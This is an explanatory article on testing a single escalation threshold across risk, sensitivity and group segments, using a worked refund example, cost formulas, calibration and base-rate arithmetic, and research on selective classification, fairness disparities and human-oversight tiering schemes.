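# Testing an escalation threshold across risk and sensitivity segments

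## What is an escalation threshold, and what does it mean to test one by segment?

An escalation threshold is the score at which an automated system stops deciding a case alone and passes it to a person. A shop might use one for refunds, a bank for loan applications, and a website for reported posts. The simplest design uses the same threshold for every case. Testing it by segment means sorting the cases into groups before the system decides them, then checking in each group whether the system makes few enough mistakes on the cases it decides alone. The overall error rate can look acceptable even when the system makes too many mistakes in a small group where they are serious, because a large group of easy, harmless cases can dominate the average.

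### From case to decision

Suppose an online shop uses an automated system to handle refunds. A customer asks for her money back for a broken kettle. The system processes her request and order history and answers "refund" with a score of 0.94, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The cut-off is 0.90, so the shop pays without anyone reviewing the case. If the score had been 0.86, a member of staff would have decided.

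DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model language-model agents in the same steps. The agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability that it is correct, and escalates if the estimate falls below the cut-off. In their model, the best cut-off depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with taking up a person's time. They add that every action an agent takes involves an implicit decision about whether to escalate. For example, an agent that sends an email without asking has in effect cleared some threshold, whether or not anybody wrote one down.

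The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, which made refusing to answer a separate outcome with its own weight. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how error and rejection rates trade against each other. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates Chow's rule as rejecting a case whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed cut-off. Later work calls this approach selective classification or selective prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. In their method, the user sets a tolerable risk, and the network rejects as many cases as necessary to stay within it, with high probability. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed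 "learning to defer", in which the decision to pass a case on depends on both the model's uncertainty and how well the human reviewer is likely to handle the case.

### What there is to count

Two quantities describe any such system, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard definitions. Let g(x) be 1 if the system decides case x alone and 0 if it passes the case on. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, in other words the share that the system decides without a person. The risk is the average loss over the accepted cases only:

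risk = E[loss × g] ÷ E[g]

The automated error rate is the share of wrong decisions among the cases the system decides without a person. It equals the selective risk, as the term is used in the technical literature, when a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0.

Suppose a system receives 100 refund requests. It decides 80 of them alone, so coverage is 80%, and it gets one wrong, so the automated error rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. Dividing by all 100 requests would give 1%, which understates the error rate, and the understatement grows as coverage shrinks. The system sends the other 20 requests to staff, but would have decided 17 of them correctly. Those 17 are needless escalations. The one wrong decision is a missed escalation, a case that should have gone to a person and did not. Missed escalations can outnumber errors. If the shop requires a person to handle any request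 mentioning an injury, an automated refund in such a case is a missed escalation even when the refund was correct.

A higher cut-off normally lowers both the error rate and coverage. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) shows how sharply coverage can fall, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. With no cut-off, the model was right 35% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.4, it decided 23% of cases and was right on 64% of them; at 0.8, it decided only 3% and was right on 93% of those. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheap automatic judge, JEV, that escalates to a stronger model instead of a person. At a cut-off of 0.9, it escalated only 23% of items, and the two models together scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for the stronger model alone. JEV therefore decided 77% of items at 0.9, while the hospital model decided 3% at 0.8, so a cut-off means very little until one knows which system produces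 the scores and on what cases.

An operator usually wants the most coverage available at a tolerable error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this problem as maximising coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a target. That target is the error limit, the highest error rate the operator will accept in a segment.

The cut-off and the error limit are different numbers, connected by calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With perfect calibration, a refund decision scored 0.90 has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and one scored 0.99 has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The automated error rate is the average of these chances over all the cases that meet the cut-off. Whether it is under 2% depends on how many cases score just above 0.90 and how many score near 1.

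Calibration can also look good on average but be poor in nearly every segment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the escalation rate of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It was 38 percentage points too low on one slice of a loan application dataset and 27 points too high on one slice of a Wikipedia comment dataset.

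The base rate is how common the condition being looked for is within a segment. If 2 in 100 small refund requests and 10 in 100 large ones are fraudulent, the base rates of fraud are 2% and 10%. If a fraud alarm catches the same share of frauds in both groups and goes off for the same share of honest customers, a larger share of its alarms will be false among the small requests.

The person who receives an escalated case can also be wrong. Madras and colleagues describe a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. Deferring to the doctor would add errors, so the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without experiments, accordingly recommends that testers log whether the reviewer of each case corrected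 a machine error, let one through, changed something that was right, or passed an ambiguous case further up.

### Scores that run the other way

Many systems escalate on a high score instead of a low one, but the logic is the same. A fraud filter gives each payment a risk score and sends high-scoring payments to an investigator. Live face recognition compares a passer-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when the match score is high. The only action the fraud filter takes alone is to let a payment through, so a fraudulent payment below the threshold is a missed escalation and an honest payment above it is a needless one.

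Raising a confidence cut-off sends more cases to people, while raising a risk cut-off sends fewer, which is easy to get wrong when reading test results. Some designs use both. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), a decision can be automated only if confidence reaches one cut-off and risk does not exceed another, among other conditions.

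If a risk score is a calibrated probability of fraud, the system is as sure at 0.99 as at 0.01, and the doubtful payments are in the middle. Madras and colleagues describe a scheme with two cut-offs on one score. The system answers no below the lower cut-off and yes above the upper one, and it sends the cases in between to a person. A filter that sends people only the highest-scoring cases is escalating them because of what is at stake, not because the system is in doubt.

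### Four kinds of segment

A segment is a group of cases defined before the decision. Some informative groupings are possible only afterwards. *READY or Not* (2026), for example, groups the output of several AI systems by the verdict each one predicted. The systems succeeded 86% of the time when they predicted "yes" and 34% when they predicted that the case was medically ambiguous, yet their mean stated confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. This grouping reveals serious miscalibration, but it can't be used to sort incoming cases because the systems haven't yet predicted a verdict.

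Testers define segments in four ways, one of which is by how much harm an error would do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) sorts fifteen permissions an AI agent might receive into three risk tiers. In its recommended configuration, the model needs a confidence of 0.8 to grant a permission in the riskiest tier but only 0.4 in the safest.

Another is the sensitivity of the matter, meaning that the case calls for a person even if the right answer is obvious. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates chats that the system escalated because the question was beyond it from chats that it escalated because the customer seemed frustrated or sceptical. The results of human intervention differed markedly between the two. (These triggers fire during a chat, so they are not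 segments themselves, but they show that "the machine cannot cope" and "this person needs a human" are separate reasons to escalate.)

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difficult case. A case may be ambiguous, because the available facts fit more than one answer or the model is too simple to separate them, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn the boundary between answers but not which regions their training data covered, so their confidence scores can flag an ambiguous case and miss a novel one. Catching novel cases takes a separate check that measures how unusual each case is and escalates it when that score is high.

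Finally, testers can group cases by the people affected. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) computed coverage and accuracy separately for each group at the same threshold. They found that a stricter threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy in one group. Their groups are defined partly by the true answer. For example, one group is patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device. A tester with labelled records can measure results for that group, but a live system cannot identify its members in advance because it is still trying to determine whether there is fluid.

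A test should keep harm, sensitivity, difficulty and the people affected separate, because combining them into one scale from "easy" to "risky" hides the differences it needs to measure. A £15 refund with a smudged receipt is hard to judge, but a mistake would be harmless. A mistake on a £4,000 refund would hurt, even if a clean invoice makes the case easy. A cancelled order for funeral flowers may be both cheap and easy, but the shop may still want a person to answer. Harm affects how low the error limit should be, and sensitivity affects whether the system should decide at all. Difficulty helps predict where the errors will be, and grouping by people shows who is affected by them. A tester who labels the hard cases "high risk" will group the £4,000 refund with thousands of small ones and won't learn how often the system gets large refunds wrong.

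A confidence score measures, at best, how difficult a case is. The flowers and the £4,000 invoice both clear the threshold with a score of 0.94, and the score reflects neither the grief in the first case nor the money in the second.

### The refund system on test

The shop tests its system on 10,000 past cases for which staff have established the right decision. It sorts them by the harm a wrong decision would do: 8,000 are low risk, 1,700 medium and 300 high. The system escalates below a confidence of 0.90 in all three segments, and the shop has set an error limit of 2% in every one. (El-Yaniv and Wiener happen to use the same 2% to illustrate an error constraint. A real shop might well want a stricter limit for the high-risk cases, but one limit keeps the comparison simple.)

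The high-risk segment is only 3% of the test. Thirty wrong automated decisions there would add just 0.3 percentage points to the error rate over all 10,000 cases, but would mean that at least one in ten automated high-risk decisions was wrong. The limit therefore has to hold in each segment separately. Lonkar proposes the same principle for reading financial documents, where a good total score must not make up for mistakes in critical fields such as amounts or minus signs.

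The shop also has to set the limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved. Lonkar insists on this. The permission-scoping experiment used a standard set in advance, which required, among other things, a precision of at least 0.90 for any configuration to be called deployable.

The test then has three possible results for each segment. The observed error rate is only an estimate, so the test compares the range of plausible true rates with the 2% limit. If the whole range is below 2%, the segment is within the limit. If the whole range is above 2%, the segment is over the limit. If the range includes 2%, there is not enough data to tell.

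A segment with no observed errors can easily end up in that last position. If the system decides 50 high-risk cases alone and gets every one right, its true error rate could still be over the limit. A system with a true error rate of 4%, twice the limit, would get all 50 right about one time in eight. Lonkar points out that zero observed errors still leave an upper bound on the error rate above zero, and would pass a critical field only if that upper bound meets the limit. By that standard, "not enough data" is not a pass, and the shop has no grounds yet for letting the system decide those refunds alone.

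## Why can one threshold work in some segments and fail in others?

The shop's system applies the same cut-off of 0.90 to a £15 refund and a £4,000 one. Whether 0.90 suits both depends on how much harm a mistake does, how closely confidence matches accuracy, how the scores are distributed, and how often fraud, or whatever else the system looks for, occurs. All of these can differ between segments.

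### Mistakes cost more in some segments

Suppose a review costs the shop £5 in staff time. A wrong decision costs £50 in the low-risk segment, £250 in the medium one and £5,000 in the high one, counting lost customers and legal trouble as well as the refund itself. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × error cost. If it escalates, the shop pays for the review. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

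review cost < (1 − p) × error cost

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in Theorem 1 that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated system. Acting and escalating have the same expected cost at the threshold. Escalating has the lower expected cost below it, and the system should decide alone above it.

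The rule gives the shop a threshold of 0.90 for low-risk refunds, 0.98 for medium and 0.999 for high, so the existing cut-off is right for the first segment and far too low for the last. In both of these segments, the system will get about five of every 100 refunds that score 0.95 wrong, and reviewing all 100 costs £500. Five mistakes cost £250 in the low-risk segment, so the system should decide those refunds alone, but they cost £25,000 in the high-risk segment, so those refunds should be reviewed.

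The right threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a high-risk refund needed a £500 investigation instead of a £5 check, its threshold would also be 0.90. A wrong threshold does no harm if no cases fall between it and the right one. If every high-risk refund scored either below 0.90 or above 0.999, the shop's threshold would produce the same decisions as the right one.

The formula leaves out reviewer error, because in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model the right answer is whatever the person would have preferred. If the shop's staff get a share e of cases wrong, and their mistakes cost as much as the system's, then escalating costs the review plus e × error cost. Putting this into the comparison gives

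p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost) − e

so reviewer error lowers every threshold by e.

| Segment | Cost of a mistake | Threshold if reviewers are always right | Threshold if reviewers are wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | £50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Medium risk | £250 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| High risk | £5,000 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

Subtracting the staff's 2% error rate from the threshold affects the two segments very differently. The chance of error at which the system should escalate rises from 10% to 12% in the low-risk segment, and from 0.1% to 2.1% in the high-risk segment. The threshold can't rise above 1 − e, here 0.98, however expensive mistakes become, because it makes no sense to pay staff who are right 98% of the time to redo cases that the system gets right 99% of the time. If staff got 10% of high-risk refunds wrong, the threshold would be 0.899, and the shop's 0.90 would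 happen to be about right.

The formula also treats e as constant. Staff may struggle with the same smudged receipts as the system, which would make e larger for the cases the system escalates. A shop that measured e on a random sample of refunds would then set its thresholds too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain, although their model treats them as known. For expensive mistakes, a rough estimate is often enough. Halving the cost of a high-risk mistake to £2,500 lowers the threshold only from 0.999 to 0.998, still far above 0.90, while halving the cost of a low-risk mistake to £25 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80.

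### Confidence is less accurate in some segments

The cost rule works only if the system is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95. Suppose that in one segment it is overconfident by a constant amount μ, so it reports p + μ when its true probability of being right is p. It escalates when p + μ is below the cut-off, that is, when p is below the cut-off minus μ. With a cut-off of 0.90, the effective threshold is 0.85 if the system is overconfident by 0.05 and 0.95 if it is underconfident by 0.05. If three segments have different biases, a single cut-off therefore acts as three different thresholds.

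Expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, Theorem 2). A larger bias affects more cases. An overconfident system decides some cases alone that would have a lower expected cost if staff reviewed them, and an underconfident one sends staff some cases that it should have decided.

A small bias does much more damage where the threshold is high. If scores are overconfident by 0.01, a low-risk refund that just meets the 0.90 threshold has an 89% chance of being right. Deciding it without review costs £5.50 on average, against £5 for a review, so the shop loses 50p. With the same bias, a high-risk refund that just meets the 0.999 threshold has a 98.9% chance of being right. Deciding it without review costs £55 on average, so the shop loses £50. Underconfidence of 0.01 would keep every score at or below 0.99, and the system would send all the high-risk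 refunds to staff. Segments where errors are expensive therefore need scores that are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A test over all 10,000 refunds can't show whether they are, because biases in different segments can cancel out, as they did for GPT-5-mini.

In a well-known case from American health care, the same score meant different things for different groups of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial tool that ranked patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The health system they studied used two cut-offs on one score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and it referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them. (Identification did not guarantee a place. Enrolled patients accounted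 for only 1.3% of the sample.)

The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the tool's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The tool predicted each patient's health care costs. It did not use race as an input, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including barriers to getting care and distrust of the health system.

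The score was close to accurate in predicting spending for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the score understated Black patients' need, so they had to be sicker to reach either cut-off. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this as label bias, in which developers train a model on a convenient stand-in for the outcome they care about.

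Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Referral to a doctor did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If patients had been chosen at random at each score level, at the same enrolment rates, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

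A tester who checked this score against spending would have found nothing wrong. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted a refund decision as right whenever the customer did not complain, because some customers complain less than others.

### Scores spread out differently in some segments

Even perfect calibration does not guarantee equal error rates across segments. Suppose the system accurately scores 100 refunds in one segment at 0.99 and 100 in another at 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.90, it decides all 200 alone. On average it gets one wrong in the first segment and eight in the second, so the second is far over the shop's 2% limit. But if a mistake costs £50, deciding a refund in the second segment alone costs £4 on average, which is less than a £5 review. A segment can therefore exceed the error limit, which applies to its average, even when every automated decision in it passes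 the cost rule, which applies to each case. The shop needs to know which standard matters to it before it changes the threshold.

If the scores are calibrated, raising the cut-off never increases the automated error rate, because the remaining cases are the ones most likely to be right. Jones and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold for real classifiers. They used five datasets that each contain a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, most blond people are women, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair can learn to rely on gender. It then does badly on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos.

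The researchers trained standard classifiers, measured each one's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, and raised the confidence cut-off step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but it did not always rise for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any cut-off.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy as the cut-off rises |
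|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | Rises at some cut-offs, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lung in X-rays | A chest tube or other support device | Rises at some cut-offs, falls at others |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | A mention of Christianity | Rises at some cut-offs, falls at others |
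| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin of each case, which is the system's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. On their scale, a confidence of 0 is a toss-up. Ordering a group's cases by margin puts the confident mistakes on the far left, the doubtful cases in the middle and the confident correct answers on the far right. A cut-off removes the doubtful cases, so accuracy on the rest depends on how many are at each end.

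Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1, +0.25 and −0.25. With no cut-off, the system is right on 84%, 60% and 40% of cases. With a cut-off of 1, it is right on 96%, 68% and 32% of the cases it still decides. The gap between the first two groups widens from 24 points to 27. The third group gets worse because more of its cases fall below −1 than above +1. If the first group makes up 95% of all cases and the third the other 5%, average accuracy rises from 82% to 94%, so an overall report would look excellent even though accuracy fell in the third group.

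Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Bell curves qualify, as do many distributions with two humps. For these distributions, if accuracy starts at 50% or more, it rises steadily as the cut-off rises, and if it starts below 50%, it falls steadily. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. Any such group is also badly calibrated, because a classifier's confidence in the likelier of two answers is never below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, but their accuracy first rose and then fell. Their margins had long left tails, which the theorem does not cover.

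A group can improve and still do worse than it would under an even-handed system. To check for this, the real classifiers were compared with a baseline that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each cut-off but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline.

Jones and colleagues also prove that matching the comparison is hard when the groups' error rates start far apart. A rising cut-off removes borderline cases first. If the system is wrong on 30% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, borderline cases must make up at least six times as large a share of the worst group as of everyone else for that group to match the comparison. When they instead trained models to do well on the worst group, the error rates started closer together and a rising cut-off generally helped every group.

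Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which earlier research had found that classifiers rely on misleading cues. In the X-ray data, they strengthened the cue by making the device match the diagnosis in 90% of training cases. The experiments therefore show how a single threshold can affect a group, but not how often such effects occur.

Some later evidence suggests that the problem depends heavily on the data. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three ready-made models that match images to text descriptions, using Waterbirds again and NICO++, which has photos of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. The confidence score was the gap between the model's top two answers. The worst group did clearly worse than under the random comparison in five of the six tests on Waterbirds, but in none of the three on NICO++.

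Sahoo and colleagues also looked at coverage. They prove that groups can have equal coverage at every possible threshold only if the scores are statistically independent of the group, which is a demanding condition. At a target of 80% coverage on Waterbirds, the least-covered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. Using the raw strength of the top answer as the score cut this to between 4 and 6 points, at the price of 1.5 to 2.3 points more error overall. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the models, adding random noise to the original score would have worked at least as well. A score that treats groups more evenly on one dataset may therefore do harm on another. (The groups here are backgrounds and contexts, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from them.)

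Coverage may differ between segments simply because some contain harder cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions, with a threshold set for 80% coverage. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases whatever the pupil's gender, but on 15% to 18% in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% in Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

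Small groups can also get more escalations because they are small. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026), a preprint under review, illustrates this with a standard formula that estimates a rate as (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2) after K positive cases out of N. The estimate is about 1% with no positive cases out of 100, but 20% with none out of three, because three cases are weak evidence. The paper argues that a confidence threshold therefore abstains most often on the smallest groups, where minorities are over-represented. In the Adult dataset, a common benchmark, 37% of non-white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded details, compared with 9% of white people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

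Jones and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which the system is confident but wrong about a small group. O'Neill and Costello also describe how this can happen when training methods designed for stable predictions merge small groups into larger ones, so that the majority's pattern overrides theirs. A small segment may get too many escalations or too few, and its size alone is not enough to predict which.

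For systems that predict numbers, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proposes a minimum standard called monotonic selective risk, which requires performance to improve in every subgroup as coverage falls. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still lists uneven deferral as a risk, and adds that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

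### Fraud is rarer in some segments

The shop also has a fraud alarm that escalates on a high risk score. The base rates of fraud are again 2% for small requests and 10% for large ones. In both segments, the alarm catches 90% of frauds (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of honest customers alone (its specificity). Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are correct:

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

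| Out of 10,000 requests | Small requests | Large requests |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 1,000 |
| Frauds that set off the alarm | 180 | 900 |
| Honest customers who set off the alarm | 490 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 27% | 67% |
| Share of fraud among requests let through | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The alarm distinguishes frauds from honest customers equally well in both segments, but nearly three-quarters of the alarms on small requests are false. For 67% of the alarms on small requests to be real fraud, the alarm would have to go off for only 0.9% of honest customers instead of 5%, while still catching 90% of frauds.

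Few of the alarms on large requests are false, but among the requests the system lets through, the fraud rate is more than five times as high for large requests as for small ones. Raising the shared cut-off to spare honest customers with small requests would let more of the large frauds through.

A risk score that is a calibrated probability of fraud in each segment already accounts for the base rate there. Many scores instead measure how closely a case resembles a known pattern, and a case with the same score is less likely to be fraud where fraud is rare. Calibrating on both segments together does not solve this. With equal numbers of small and large requests, 53% of all alarms would be correct, but the share would be much lower among small requests and higher among large ones.

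### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same segment. For example, different base rates can produce different calibration, and the worst group in CelebA had both poor calibration and an unfavourable spread of scores. The causes need different remedies, and the symptoms below help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Visible symptom |
|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Confidence is accurate and error rates are similar, but the mistakes in one segment cost far more than reviews would have, or the reviews in another cost more than the mistakes they prevent. |
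| Unequal calibration | Among cases with the same score, the system is right more often in one segment than in another. |
| Unequal score distributions | Coverage differs sharply between segments. As the cut-off rises, accuracy improves faster in one segment than in another, and may even fall in the worst one. |
| Unequal base rates | The alarm catches the same share of frauds and flags the same share of honest customers in every segment, but a much smaller share of its alarms is correct where fraud is rare. |

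## How should the test cases be divided, sampled and labelled?

The shop needs to group its refunds sensibly, check enough of them in each group and find out which decisions were right, because a mistake in any of these steps can make a bad threshold look good in the test.

### Rules for a usable segment

The shop must be able to identify a case's segment before the decision, so that it knows which error limit applies. It can define segments by the amount, the product or the customer's history, but not by whether the customer later disputes the decision.

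The definition must also leave out the outcome. Suppose the system decides 10,000 refunds alone and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Customers dispute half of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. The disputed refunds are then 100 wrong decisions and 98 right ones, an error rate of about 50%, compared with about 1% for the rest. This gap exists only because mistakes cause disputes.

Segments defined by the system's own score have a similar fault. If the scores are any good, refunds scored 0.91 will contain more errors than refunds scored 0.99, but this doesn't identify any type of customer or purchase that the system handles badly.

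Past outcomes can still suggest which segments to define. Microsoft's guide *Optimize fraud control with scenario segmentation in Dynamics 365 Fraud Protection* recommends finding product types with unusually high or low fraud rates and giving each its own cut-off. In its example, a seller rejects gift-card purchases with a risk score above 400 but subscriptions only above 700. This fits the rule because the seller can recognise a gift-card purchase at checkout. The seller should then test the new segment on purchases that weren't used to choose it.

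The shop should fix its segments before it sees any results. Suppose it calls refunds above £1,000 high risk, and the system gets four of 100 such refunds wrong. Three of those mistakes are among the 30 refunds between £1,000 and £1,200. If the shop moves the boundary to £1,200, the high-risk segment has one mistake in 70 refunds, and its observed error rate falls from 4% to 1.4%. The other three mistakes are now counted with thousands of smaller refunds, where they barely change the error rate.

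Searching the results for bad segments can produce false alarms. If a tester tries 20 unrelated groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The tester can avoid this by searching for bad segments in one half of the data and using the other half to test any that are found.

It also helps if the system's developers can't choose the segment boundaries alone. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks manage the risks of AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) says that banks' performance thresholds need to be clearly documented and agreed by both the developers and the staff who validate the model. The same arrangement would suit segment boundaries.

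A segment should match a real difference in harm or treatment. Splitting refunds by day of the week would give the shop seven small groups with the same error limit and reviewers, and each would need its own test cases. Microsoft warns that every extra segment also takes effort to maintain. A mistake may do the same harm to older and younger customers, but the shop still needs separate figures for them to find out whether it treats them equally well. MAS describes banks making such comparisons, partly because they can reveal problems that aren't obvious in the combined data.

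### Published tiering schemes

A shop can base its harm tiers on an existing scheme. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, sorts AI agents' actions into three tiers by their impact and by whether anyone can undo them. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It may also take medium-risk actions, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval.

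For testing purposes, the middle tier belongs with the automated cases. The operator knows about the action but doesn't decide it, so a mistake there counts towards the automated error rate.

The MAS scheme rates whole uses of AI instead of single actions. Most of the banks MAS reviewed considered three things: the impact on the bank, its customers and others; the complexity of the AI or the novelty of its use; and the bank's reliance on the AI, including how much autonomy the AI has and whether people are involved. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (November 2025) proposed that all financial institutions assess their AI on these three dimensions.

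MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the factors to assess include the system's autonomy and the consequences of poor performance. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for proofreading emails. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms have until October 2027 to meet some of the expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest.

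| | AWS | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the scheme rates | An action that an agent might take | A use of AI within a firm |
| Main criteria | Impact and reversibility | Impact, complexity and reliance (2024 review and 2025 draft) |
| What the rating affects | Whether a person must approve the action | How strict the firm's controls are, including testing and monitoring |

Both schemes would need some adapting to separate a £15 refund from a £4,000 one. MAS's scheme would give the whole refund system one rating. AWS's would treat "issue a refund" as one action, unless the policy also took the amount into account.

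Two of MAS's criteria are also unsuitable for dividing test cases, although they make sense for deciding how closely to supervise a system. Complexity affects how likely errors are rather than how much harm they cause. Using reliance can be circular. Suppose the shop puts £4,000 refunds in a lower tier because staff review them all, and then lets the system decide everything in that tier. Those refunds would no longer get the review that justified the lower tier. The shop should therefore rate the harm as if nobody would check the decision.

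Reversibility is worth borrowing from AWS, but it can depend on which mistake the system makes. The shop can apologise for wrongly refusing a refund and pay it the next day, but it may never recover money it wrongly pays to a fraudster.

### Cases in the wrong segment

Suppose the system decides all 300 high-risk refunds alone and gets nine wrong, an error rate of 3%. Thirty of these refunds are for orders that customers paid for in instalments. The sorting software reads only the last instalment, so it puts them in the low-risk segment. Refunds on instalments are also hard to calculate, and these 30 account for five of the nine mistakes. The high-risk segment now shows four mistakes in 270, or 1.5%, and appears to meet the 2% limit. The other five mistakes raise the low-risk segment's error rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

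Sorting mistakes in the other direction also matter because the low-risk segment is large. If the software wrongly puts 5% of low-risk refunds in the high-risk segment, that adds 400 refunds to the 300 that belong there. Suppose the system gets 4% of the high-risk refunds wrong and 0.5% of the low-risk ones. The mixed segment then contains 14 mistakes in 700 refunds. That 2% error rate equals the limit, although the true rate for high-risk refunds is twice as high.

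Staff who audit a refund should therefore check its segment as well as the decision. When information is missing, the shop can apply the stricter segment's rules, but it should count those refunds separately in the test. Otherwise, they will dilute the high-risk segment in the same way.

It is also risky to let the model that decides a case choose its segment. A model that misreads £4,000 as £40 may file the refund as low risk and then approve it confidently. AWS advises enforcing the tiers through policies at a gateway, before the agent can act. According to Fintech News Singapore, an industry framework backed by MAS also lets firms authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before anything happens.

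### Cases in more than one segment

A £4,000 refund for a cancelled funeral is both high risk and sensitive. The system can handle it in only one way, so the shop needs a rule for when the two segments conflict. The simplest rule is to follow the stricter segment, so that a person decides if either segment requires it.

In the test results, the refund can count in both segments, as long as nobody adds the segment totals together, which would count it twice. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, grouped records of possible problems on insurers' websites into recurring patterns. One record could belong to several patterns, so adding up the pattern totals would give 21,459 records, about a quarter more than the 17,076 distinct records.

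Two segments can each have a low error rate while the system often fails on cases that belong to both. Suppose it gets two of 280 high-risk refunds wrong when the customer writes in English and three of 20 when the customer writes in another language. The high-risk error rate is five in 300, or 1.7%. The error rate for all refunds in other languages could also be under 2% if most of them are small and easy. But the system is wrong on 15% of the high-risk refunds in other languages.

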